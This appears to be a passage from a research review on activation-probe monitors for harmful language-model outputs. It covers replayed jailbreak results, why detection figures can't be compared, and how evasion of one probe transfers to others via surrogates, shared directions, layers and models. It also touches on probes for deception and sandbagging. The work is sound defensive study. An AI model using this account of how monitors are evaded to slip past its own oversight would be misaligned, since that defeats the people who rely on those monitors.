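Reflection AI came closer to testing resistance when it ran the probe on attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the testing company Gray Swan. Shade had tried to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and 1,282 of its 15,507 attacks (8.27%) had succeeded. The probe flagged 1,171 of these successes before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. It missed the remaining 87, or 0.56% of all attacks.

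Alfano and colleagues describe Shade's attacks as adaptive because they adapted to Beam. The probe wasn't running when Shade made the attacks, and Shade received no feedback from it. Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if it uses feedback from a monitor, so these attacks were non-adaptive by their definition. Alfano and colleagues state that they measured the interception of recorded attacks.

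To see why that is different, let $h_i$ be 1 if attack $i$ produced a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the monitor flags the attack. The success rate in a replay of $N$ attacks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i(1-m_i)$$

Adding the monitor to a replay changes only $m_i$, because the list of attacks is already fixed. In a live test, a block would affect what the attacker tried next, so the list would change too. The probe would have turned 1,195 of Shade's successes into failures, and the recording can't show how Shade would have responded.

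Some attackers might do worse in a live test than in a replay, because blocks waste time and can cause them to lose their account. But the best possible attacker would do at least as well, since they could ignore the feedback and send the same attacks. The 0.56% is therefore an optimistic figure for a defender who expects skilled attackers to notice the probe. It is most informative about people who don't know the probe exists and never learn it has flagged them.

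The probe's misses were also unevenly spread across behaviours, which the average doesn't show. Before monitoring, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours. With the probe, 16 behaviours still had an unflagged success. All 87 attacks that got through were on those 16, an average of more than five each, which suggests that the probe is weak on particular behaviours rather than missing attacks at random. The probe would give little protection against someone who wants one of those 16 behaviours and can try as often as Shade did, even without feedback.

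### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The replay alone gives three failure rates for the same probe, depending on what is counted. The probe missed 0.56% of all attacks and 6.8% of the attacks that worked on Beam, and for 18% of the behaviours it missed at least one successful attack. Google's 42.46% is most comparable to the 6.8%, because both measure how often a monitor missed something that would have caused harm. But Google's probe read only the prompt, while Reflection AI's could also raise an alarm during the answer, and the attacks came from different programs.

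Anthropic's figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts counts successful strategies, and a tester may send thousands of attempts while developing one strategy, so the figure isn't an evasion rate. A strategy that got answers to five of the eight questions wouldn't be counted, although it would be enough for an attacker who needed only one of those five answers.

The threshold also changes the results. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight in choosing the threshold, the selected design missed 7.67% of known jailbreaks instead of 2.41%, and 69.61% of the rewrites instead of 42.46%, but it flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%. The attention-trained probe in Google's results missed hardly any attacks but flagged nearly half of the long harmless prompts, too many for deployment. Anthropic tuned its system to refuse very little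 ordinary traffic, while Reflection AI set its threshold using harmless conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

The subject of the requests also matters. Google and Reflection AI tested cybersecurity, where a harmful request can look almost the same as one from someone defending a network. Anthropic tested questions about weapons of mass destruction, which may be easier to separate from everyday use.

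A fair ranking of the monitors would require the same attackers to work against each one while it was running, with the same time and feedback. Every threshold would also have to be set to flag the same share of the same harmless traffic. Anthropic's series of bounty programmes comes closest, but the guarded model, the rewards and half of the questions changed during the series.

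## Why evasion of one monitor can carry over to another

A defender who runs two monitors needs to know whether an attack that evades the first will probably evade the second. Most of the theory on this comes from research on image and malware classifiers. It also applies to activation monitors, but there an attacker may change either the text a model reads or, with enough access, the numbers inside the model, and these two kinds of change transfer very differently.

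### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues define transfer using the target's loss, a number that is high when a classifier is confidently wrong. The target is the classifier that the attacker wants to fool but didn't use to prepare the attack. The transfer of an attack is the target's loss on the input that the attacker prepared against a surrogate:

$$T = \ell(y,\ \mathbf{x}+\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}},\ \mathbf{w})$$

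Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original input, $y$ is its correct label, $\mathbf{w}$ is the target's parameters, and $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ is the change the attacker found using the surrogate. $T$ is a matter of degree, but evasion at a fixed threshold either happens or doesn't, so an attack can raise the target's loss a good deal and still leave the score above the threshold.

To see what $T$ depends on, they treat the loss as a straight line near $\mathbf{x}$. The slope of that line is the gradient, written $\nabla\ell$ for the target and $\nabla\hat{\ell}$ for the surrogate. If the attacker makes a change of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest, the target's loss rises by

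$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|_2} = \varepsilon\, S\, R \;\le\; \varepsilon\, S$$

$S$ is the length of the target's gradient, so it measures how sensitive the target is. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If $\varepsilon$ is 3 and $S$ is 2, the target's loss rises by 6 when $R$ is 1 and by 3 when $R$ is 0.5. When $R$ is negative, the attack lowers the target's loss. An attacker with the target's own gradient could raise the loss by the maximum, $\varepsilon S$.

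A large $S$ isn't necessarily bad for a defender. Multiplying a linear probe's weights and threshold by ten makes $S$ ten times larger but doesn't change the probe's decisions. How easily an attacker can evade the probe depends on how sensitive the score is relative to its distance from the threshold. Demontis and colleagues similarly warn against comparing $S$ between different types of classifier. Within one type, they found that simpler versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool.

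The third factor isn't in the formula. It is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which they define as

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\{\hat{\ell}^{\,2}\} - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\{\hat{\ell}\}^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over surrogates trained on different samples of similar data. Suppose an attacker trains one surrogate on 1,000 conversations and another on a fresh 1,000, and the two give very different losses on the same input. An input that fools the first surrogate may then be exploiting an accident of its training sample, and the target has no reason to share that accident.

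Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s and on detectors of Android malware. Attacks transferred less well from surrogates whose losses varied more. When the gradients of a surrogate and its target were better aligned, the two models were vulnerable to more similar attacks. On the digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it, so an attacker's lack of data is not a reliable protection.

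Random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, were easy to fool on the digits but much more robust on the malware. The digit attacks could alter nearly every pixel slightly, while the malware attacks altered only a few features and so didn't affect many of the trees. Transfer therefore depends on what the attacker can change as well as on the two classifiers.

The straight-line formula is exact for two linear probes that read the same activation if the attacker can change that activation directly. The slope of a linear probe's score is its weight vector, which is the same everywhere. $S$ is then the length of the second probe's weight vector, and $R$ is the cosine between the two weight vectors.

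### The same function in different coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple model to show why the kind of change matters. Take two networks that give the same output for every input but store their internal numbers differently. The first turns an input $x$ into an activation $\phi(x)$ and takes a weighted sum of it. The second does the same after a matrix $Q$ has rearranged the coordinates:

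$$f(x) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{f}(x) = \tilde{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\tilde{\phi}(x), \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{w}} = Q^{\top}\mathbf{w}$$

The two rearrangements cancel, because $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\tilde{\phi}(x) = \mathbf{w}^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$. This holds for every input, including one an attacker has altered, so any change to the input has the same effect on both networks.

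By contrast, adding the same vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to both networks' activations usually changes their outputs by different amounts. The first output changes by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and the second by $\mathbf{w}\cdot(Q\boldsymbol{\delta})$.

Suppose two networks each have an activation made of the same two numbers, but store them in opposite orders. The first network outputs its first number, and the second outputs its second number. For some input, their activations are (5, 1) and (1, 5), so both output 5. If rewording the input changes the first activation to (2, 1), it changes the second to (1, 2), and both networks output 2. But if an attacker subtracts 3 from the first number inside each network, the activations become (2, 1) and (−2, 5), so the first network outputs 2 and the second still outputs 5.

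When $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, the size of the loss in transfer has a simple form. The most effective internal change against the first network points along $\mathbf{w}$. The share of its effect that carries over to the second is

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(Q\mathbf{w})}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\mathbf{w}$ and $Q\mathbf{w}$. At a cosine of 0.9, 90% of the effect carries over.

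If $Q$ is a random rotation, the cosine is usually tiny, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Keyed monitors use this property, as Aremu and colleagues explain. In $H$ dimensions, the average absolute value of the cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, and the chance that the absolute value is at least $t$ is at most $2\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)t^2)$.

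Several of the language models that Gupta and colleagues tested have activations of 4,096 numbers. For that size, the typical cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{4096\,\pi}} \approx 0.012$$

and the chance of reaching 0.1 in either direction is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4095\times 0.1^2\right) \approx 2.6\times 10^{-9}$$

which is less than three in a billion. So an internal change would typically keep about 1% of its effect. Half the time, even that 1% would push the second network's output the wrong way for the attacker.

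### How real networks compare

Gupta and colleagues tested how far the same pattern held in real networks, which don't compute identical functions or differ by random rotations. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Image changes found using some of the classifiers also fooled the others, at similar or slightly lower rates. Changes to the activations mostly didn't transfer, with a partial exception at an early layer, perhaps because the networks hadn't diverged much by that point.

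The language-model tests measured whether models would answer harmful requests and involved no monitor. Changes to the embeddings mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models with activations of the same size. But they often transferred at full strength among 13 versions of one small model that differed only in fine-tuning.

The activations help to explain the difference. When two of the fine-tuned versions were given the same text, the average cosine between their activations was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. But some of the independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on centered kernel alignment, a measure of similarity that ignores rotations. We would expect this if the models had arranged similar information in different coordinates, although the comparison used only 100 texts, and this measure can be too high in small samples.

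The result for fine-tuned versions means that a company hosting a modified open model can't assume its fine-tuning has substantially changed the original's activation coordinates.

Changes to shared text can also fail to transfer. In tests on models that accept both text and images, text attacks had success rates from 0% to 100% on models not used to prepare them. Perfect transfer in the theorem requires the two networks to compute the same function, but real models may respond quite differently to the same words.

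*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why separately trained networks often share weaknesses. When a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of them must overlap, so a change meant for one concept also affects others. Rotating all the concepts together preserves the angles between them, and the paper proves that in a simple linear network it also preserves the most effective changes to the input.

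Stevinson and colleagues then trained small networks on artificial data and varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated data, networks from different random starts arranged their concepts differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. With pairs of correlated inputs, 33% transferred. With correlations across all the inputs, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Two monitors trained on similar conversations could also end up with the same weaknesses, even if neither was copied from the other. But this is only an analogy, because the experiments used image classifiers and artificial tasks.

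### Two probes on one model

Two probes on the same layer of one model are far from the random case. Both take the same activation vector as input, in the same coordinates, so no rotation separates them. If a reworded prompt changes the activation by $\Delta\mathbf{x}$, the first probe's score changes by $\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x}$ and the second's by $\mathbf{w}_2\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x}$.

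The probes have often learned the same concept too, since their designers trained both to recognise harmful text. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that a more elaborate probe, given enough dimensions, recovered nearly the same directions as separately trained linear probes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured cosines of at least 0.8 between probes on neighbouring late layers. Training for the same purpose doesn't guarantee a high cosine, however. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found a cosine of at most 0.20 between orientation probes trained on two different sets of images.

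Whether evasion carries over can depend on the cosine between the probes. Suppose both weight lists have length 1, and a harmful case scores 3 units above each probe's threshold. The attacker moves the activation 4 units directly against the first probe, which leaves the case 1 unit below the first threshold. If the cosine is 0.9, the second score falls by $4\times 0.9 = 3.6$, to 0.6 below its threshold, and the second probe also misses the case. If the cosine is 0.3, the second score falls by only 1.2 and stays 1.8 above its threshold, so the second probe still flags the case.

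The second probe misses the case when the distance moved, multiplied by the cosine, is more than 3. A 4-unit move therefore evades it only if the cosine is above 0.75. With a cosine of 0.3, the attacker would have to move more than 10 units, and with the typical random cosine of 0.012, about 250. Moving further makes transfer more likely, but it may also make the model's response less useful to the attacker, or even harmless.

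This example assumes that the attacker can move the activation in exactly the direction they want. Someone who can change only text will usually move it sideways as well, meaning in directions that the first probe ignores. The second probe may not ignore them. Here is the same example with 2 units of sideways movement, in the direction that affects the second probe most:

| Change to the activation | Second probe's margin at cosine 0.9 | Second probe's margin at cosine 0.3 |
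|---|---|---|
| 4 units against the first probe | −0.6, missed | 1.8, flagged |
| The same, plus 2 units sideways that lower the second score | −1.5, missed | −0.1, missed |
| The same, plus 2 units sideways that raise the second score | 0.3, flagged | 3.7, flagged |

The sideways movement can reverse both results. An attacker who knows nothing about the second probe can't choose the helpful direction, but rewording a harmful request to sound harmless might move the activations in that direction anyway. For example, if both probes respond to threatening vocabulary, removing it could lower both scores even when the probes' weight lists are nearly at right angles.

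### When the ordinary cosine misleads

Probes at right angles can detect the same thing. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. They found five directions at right angles to each other that each worked well across every kind of truth they tested. A defender could therefore have two accurate probes whose cosine similarity is zero.

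They also found that the activations in their data varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, out of 8,192 dimensions, so the random case is a poor guide to ordinary text. If activations varied equally along 100 directions, two random directions in that smaller space would have a typical cosine of about 0.08. The chance of reaching 0.1 would be roughly one in three, rather than three in a billion.

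The ordinary cosine counts all 8,192 dimensions equally, including thousands in which the activations hardly move. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, study an alternative that gives more weight to the directions in which the data vary:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(\mathbf{w}_1,\mathbf{w}_2) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_2}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_1}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_2}}$$

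The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each activation value varies and how the values vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data.

Two probes can mostly agree on ordinary data even when their weights look almost opposed. For example, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. But if the first activation number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is $(100-9)/(100+9)$, or about 0.83.

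Researchers trained a probe on one dataset, tested it on another, and compared it with a second probe trained on that other dataset. In the original truthfulness tests, the weighted cosine between the two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte later found that the weighted cosine was also the better predictor in other models, layers and subjects. In the worst case, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 6% of the variation.

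They also explain why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the typical spread of scores within a class. If the classes are the same size and their scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the reference probe separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine is close to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. As $s$ grows, both quantities rise steeply and then level off in much the same way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The fit is worse when the classes are very unequal in size, as they usually are for a monitor, because harmful conversations are rare.

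These experiments measured accuracy on new data, not evasion, and which cosine is relevant to an attack depends on how the attacker can change the activation. The ordinary cosine applies to an attacker who can push the activation in any direction. With the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3), the most efficient push to lower the first probe's score would raise the second's. The weighted cosine applies to changes that resemble normal variation between texts, where a change that lowers one score would usually lower the other. A text attack could fall anywhere between these cases, because the attacker is limited to writing text but the text may be very unusual.

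### A case where transfer fails

None of this makes transfer inevitable. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) considers the pessimistic hypothesis that attacks will transfer between any two classifiers that are accurate on the same task and easy to fool. If this were true, differing from the attacker's surrogate would never protect a vulnerable monitor.

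Much of their evidence fits the hypothesis. In one test with handwritten digits, an image had to move 1.64 units on average to cross the first network's decision boundary, which separates inputs it puts in different classes. The second network's boundary was only 0.32 units away from the first, so an attack that went about 20% further than it needed to fool the first network would typically fool both. Training the second network to resist attacks increased the gap to 0.63, which still wasn't enough to prevent transfer.

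Researchers have proved that evasion must transfer between classifiers under certain conditions. They also found a small, fixed kind of change to inputs that depended on the data rather than on any classifier. When the task was to tell 3s from 7s, this change reduced the accuracy of four types of classifier from at least 98% to between 39% and 76%.

But they then built a counterexample using a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted pixels, and a quadratic one, which can also multiply pixels together. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Next, they added a pattern to two pixels near the centre of each image, giving the pixels opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

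Neither pixel alone reveals the digit, so the linear classifier did not use the pattern and kept using the shape. The quadratic classifier could multiply the two pixels, which gives a negative number for every 3 and a positive number for every 7. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but the change that fooled one did not fool the other, so fooling both required making both changes at once.

The same could happen with a linear probe and a multilayer probe on one activation. If the activation contains two independent signs of harm, and each probe relies on a different one, an attacker who hides one sign will still trigger the other probe. But using two types of probe isn't enough. Attacks transferred readily between the linear and quadratic classifiers until Tramèr and colleagues artificially added a second pattern for the quadratic one to use, and they left open whether any natural dataset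 has a pattern like it. A defender would therefore need evidence that the two probes rely on different signs.

### Where the straight-line picture breaks down

Gradients at right angles don't guarantee low transfer between nonlinear classifiers. For example, two staircase-shaped boundaries can follow the same diagonal line, with one going up wherever the other goes across. The boundaries are at right angles at almost every point, but an input that moves a reasonable distance across the diagonal crosses both.

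*TRS* (2021) shows that smoothness matters as well as alignment. A classifier is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the input changes, and a perfectly smooth one, in this sense, has the same gradient everywhere. The paper proves that attacks rarely transfer between smooth classifiers whose gradients are at right angles, provided that the attacker can make only small changes. It also gives a lower limit on transfer, which has roughly the form

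$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1-r}$$

where $r$ is the lowest cosine between the two gradients at any input, and $C$ and $k$ are positive numbers that depend on the classifiers and the size of the change. Better alignment raises this minimum. Less smooth classifiers lower it, so alignment then guarantees less. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) rewrites the paper's upper limit so that the surrogate and the target can have different smoothness and gradient sizes, which is more realistic when a defender controls only the target.

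Gradients can also change during an attack. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested, on eight pairs of image classifiers, whether alignment could predict for each image when changing the attack method would change the outcome. Alignment at the original image did not predict this for any pair, but average alignment over the whole attack had a modest association with it for all eight.

A linear probe can behave non-linearly when it combines scores from many tokens. Suppose a monitor takes the highest token score, and the two highest are 4 and 3.8. Reducing the first by 2 lowers the monitor's score by only 0.2, because the second token's score is now the highest. Extrapolating from the initial gradient would give a fall of 2. If a second monitor used the same weights but averaged over ten tokens, its score would also fall by 0.2. Reducing the first token's score further would keep lowering the average,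 but the maximum would stay at 3.8. Two monitors with identical weights, and so a cosine similarity of 1, can therefore respond differently to the same attack.

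## Transfer across probes, layers, models and sparse-autoencoder detectors

Two monitors can differ in how they were trained, which layer or model they read, or how they transform an activation before scoring it. Geometry suggests when evasion should transfer between them, but few experiments have tested this.

To measure transfer directly, a tester collects harmful responses that evade one monitor and counts how many a second monitor, which played no part in the attack, also misses. The tester then compares this count with how often the second monitor misses similar attacks that were not aimed at the first. Suppose the second monitor misses 45 of 100 evasions. Evading the first monitor made a large difference if the second normally misses only 5 of 100 comparable untargeted attacks, but little difference if it normally misses 40.

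### Retrained probes

Aremu and colleagues ran a similar test with two probes of the same kind. They trained a probe on harmful and harmless replies from a public dataset, used it to monitor the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless replies. An automated attack that ignored monitors evaded the probe in 75% of harmful responses. When the attack also took account of a second, independently trained probe, it evaded the first in 93%.

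Using the surrogate cut the share of harmful responses that the deployed probe caught from 25% to 7%, a drop of nearly three-quarters. But the probe already missed 75% of them without the surrogate, so most of the 93% it missed in the end isn't due to transfer. The result also comes from one attack on one model.

A surrogate didn't help against the two guard models in the same study. With a smaller guard model as the surrogate, evasion fell from 90% to 85% for one and from 88% to 79% for the other. Perhaps having to evade the surrogate restricted the attack without making it better at evading the real monitor. A surrogate is useful only if it makes mistakes similar to the deployed monitor's, as a retrained probe seems to.

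Aremu and colleagues explain this by saying that any retrained probe rediscovers the same direction. This is an inference, since they report no cosine between the two probes, but there is good reason to believe it. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has exactly one best solution for a given dataset, so training a linear probe twice on the same examples with the same settings will produce the same probe, whatever the random starting point.

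With different samples of similar data, the probes differ only by sampling error. This is easiest to see for a simple probe whose weights are the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the true difference between the two averages, $n$ the number of training examples in each class, $H$ the number of directions in which activations vary, and $\sigma$ the spread in each direction. Averaging $n$ examples leaves an error with variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each direction, and subtracting one average from the other doubles it. The errors in two independently trained probes are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $\mathbf{d}$, so the cosine between the probes is roughly

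$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_1,\mathbf{w}_2) \approx \frac{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2 + 2H\sigma^2/n}$$

If the class averages are $3\sigma$ apart, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples per class | Cosine if activations vary in 4,000 directions | Cosine if they vary in 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic, because Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the activations in their truthfulness data varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Other directions might detect harm just as well, but ordinary training does not favor them. A defender who retrains a probe on similar data and keeps the new weights secret should therefore expect nearly the same monitor as before.

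Training a working probe may take very few harmful examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using as few as one to ten positive examples. Using many negative examples, rather than only as many as the positives, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. A lack of harmful examples may therefore not stop someone from building a surrogate. But they measured detection, not similarity to a probe trained on plentiful data, and a probe trained on a handful of examples could detect spam well while pointing in quite a different direction. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model.

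### Probes trained on different data

More training examples reduce sampling error, but they don't make two probes similar if the probes' training data differ in kind. Such differences had a large effect in tests of deception probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which involved no attacker. The tests used three datasets of honest and deceptive replies from the safety organisation Apollo Research, covering roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). On held-out examples from a probe's own dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across all 30 tests of a probe on a dataset it hadn't trained on, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

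Probes trained on roleplaying usually gave honest replies higher suspicion scores than deceptive ones when tested on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a defender would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them.

The probes may have learned the style of each dataset instead of deception. The roleplaying replies were free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies were multiple-choice answers. Even in the smallest model, probes trained on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging data, which is suspiciously high. Another limitation is that a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote all the replies, so the small models were processing deceptive text rather than generating it. Probes trained on the activations of a model that is itself deceiving might generalise better.

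Transfer is hard to measure because a second monitor can miss an evasion for reasons unrelated to the first. Suppose a defender pairs a sandbagging probe with a roleplaying probe, and the roleplaying probe misses every sandbagging reply that evades the sandbagging probe. The roleplaying probe would have missed most of those replies anyway, so the result only looks like perfect transfer. Low transfer can also mislead, because two probes that rank the same replies in opposite orders would be hard to evade together, but only because one of them is wrong.

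### Different layers

Cunningham and colleagues' all-layer probe beat probes that read fewer layers. All the probes had the same refusal rate, and the test exchanges came from human testers whose work the team had not used for training, so the comparison is good evidence that reading more layers improves detection.

But it doesn't measure transfer, because the testers weren't trying to evade a probe at any of these layers. The success rates also don't show which attacks each probe missed. If an early-layer probe and a late-layer probe each missed 350 of the roughly 7,000 exchanges, the number that both missed could be anywhere from 0 to 350.

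The benefit of extra layers has two possible explanations. Different layers may contain different signs of harm, so an attack that hid one sign would leave the others visible. Or every layer may contain a noisy reading of the same sign, and combining the readings reduces the noise. For example, averaging nine readings with equal, independent noise cuts the noise to a third. In that case, an attack that removed the shared sign would lower all nine readings at once, so an all-layer probe could be much better at detecting ordinary attacks but no harder to evade.

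The way language models pass information between layers makes some transfer likely. Each layer adds something to the activation it receives, so the activation at a later layer $m$ equals the one at an earlier layer $\ell$ plus everything added in between. If $\mathbf{u}_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, rewording a prompt changes the score of a linear probe at layer $m$ by

$$\mathbf{w}_m\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x}_m = \mathbf{w}_m\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x}_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{m}\mathbf{w}_m\cdot\Delta\mathbf{u}_k$$

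The first term on the right is the part of the early change that persists. Suppose the two probes have weight vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 between them, and the rewording moves the early activation 4 units directly against the early probe. The persisting part then lowers the late score by 3.2. If the layers in between detect from context that the request is still harmful, they might raise the late score by 3, leaving it only 0.2 lower than before the rewording. If they don't, the evasion may carry over almost completely.

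A late layer could therefore catch requests whose harmful meaning becomes clear only after more processing. However, Tillman and Mossing tested evenly spaced layers of GPT-4o and found that detection worked best about three-quarters of the way through, rather than at the last layer. No known defensive study prepares evasions against a probe at one layer and then tests them on a held-out probe at another.

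### Different models

An ordinary probe doesn't work on a separately trained model, even when the two models have the same dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, so a probe trained on one will run on the other. But when Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the probe did no better than chance, because the two models store information in different coordinates.

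They solved the problem by describing each activation in terms of its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Every model reads the same anchors, $a_1$ to $a_k$. If $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is a model's activation for text $x$, the relative representation is

$$\mathbf{r}(x) = \big[s(\mathbf{h}(x),\mathbf{h}(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ s(\mathbf{h}(x),\mathbf{h}(a_k))\big], \qquad s(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}\right)$$

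If one anchor is about explosives and another about baking, the activation for a request for help with a bomb might be at 40 degrees to the first anchor's activation and 80 degrees to the second's, and those angles would be the first two numbers in the request's representation. Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't change the angles between them, so this method removes the kind of coordinate difference that prevented internal changes from transferring between rotated copies of a network.

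In the main version, Bakker and Louizos joined the activations of all layers into one list before measuring angles. The result has $k$ numbers whatever the size of the model, and nobody has to decide which layers correspond. They used 300 anchors for trivia and maths and 600 for safety. They then trained a linear probe on one model's angles and applied it unchanged to another model. They chose the source model whose probe worked best on the other source models, without using any labels from the target.

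| What the probe predicts | AUROC when trained on the same model | AUROC after transfer | Share of above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which trivia answer the model will choose | At least 0.995 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Which trivia answer is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Whether a guard model would label the reply unsafe | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Whether the model's maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

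The last column subtracts 0.5 from each AUROC before comparing them. For maths, 0.280 divided by 0.318 is 88%.

Performance fell most for safety monitoring, and some probes failed completely in ways the averages don't show. On one trivia dataset, every transferred probe was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The maths probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.785 for a probe trained on that model. Transferred safety probes also did much worse on two model families outside the original group, with AUROCs between 0.575 and 0.726. For these newer models, estimates from one of the two safety datasets were very uncertain because at most 4.8% of the models' replies to it were unsafe.

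Recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did, particularly for safety and for the trivia dataset that had failed on Llama-3.2-3B. A reused probe may therefore miss more attacks than its AUROC suggests.

These experiments involved no evasion, but they show that separately trained models arrange harmful and harmless examples in partly similar ways. It is reasonable to infer that this similarity, which makes a monitor portable, could also help an attacker. If two models place the same texts close together, a rewording that moves a harmful request towards harmless ones in an open model may do so in a hosted model too, which could make a surrogate on the open model useful.

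Three things limit this inference. Ordinary text can look similar to two models even if deliberately unusual text doesn't. An outsider also can't measure angles inside a hosted model without its activations, so they would have to rely on the text having a similar effect there. Finally, the attack must get a harmful response from the new model as well as evade its monitor. Aremu and colleagues sent attacks prepared on Mistral-7B to an unmonitored Qwen2.5-7B, and only 12% to 32% of them, depending on the attack type, produced a harmful response.

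### What a sparse-autoencoder detector reads

A sparse-autoencoder detector looks very different from a linear probe, but the two may read exactly the same activation. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, write the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that calculates the features, as

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E)$$

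where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $W_E$ is a matrix with one row per feature, and $\mathbf{b}_E$ is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns most features off. In a typical case, 4,096 activation numbers become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active.

The detector then adds up the features with learned weights $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. If $A$ is the set of active features for a token, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is row $i$ of $W_E$, the token's score is

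$$\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top\mathbf{z} = \sum_{i\in A}\theta_i(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i) = \Big(\sum_{i\in A}\theta_i\,\mathbf{e}_i\Big)\cdot\mathbf{x} + \sum_{i\in A}\theta_i b_i$$

The detector is a linear probe on $\mathbf{x}$ as long as the same features stay active, but its direction changes when a feature turns on or off. The cosine account of transfer therefore applies to small changes in $\mathbf{x}$, while larger changes may give the detector different weights.

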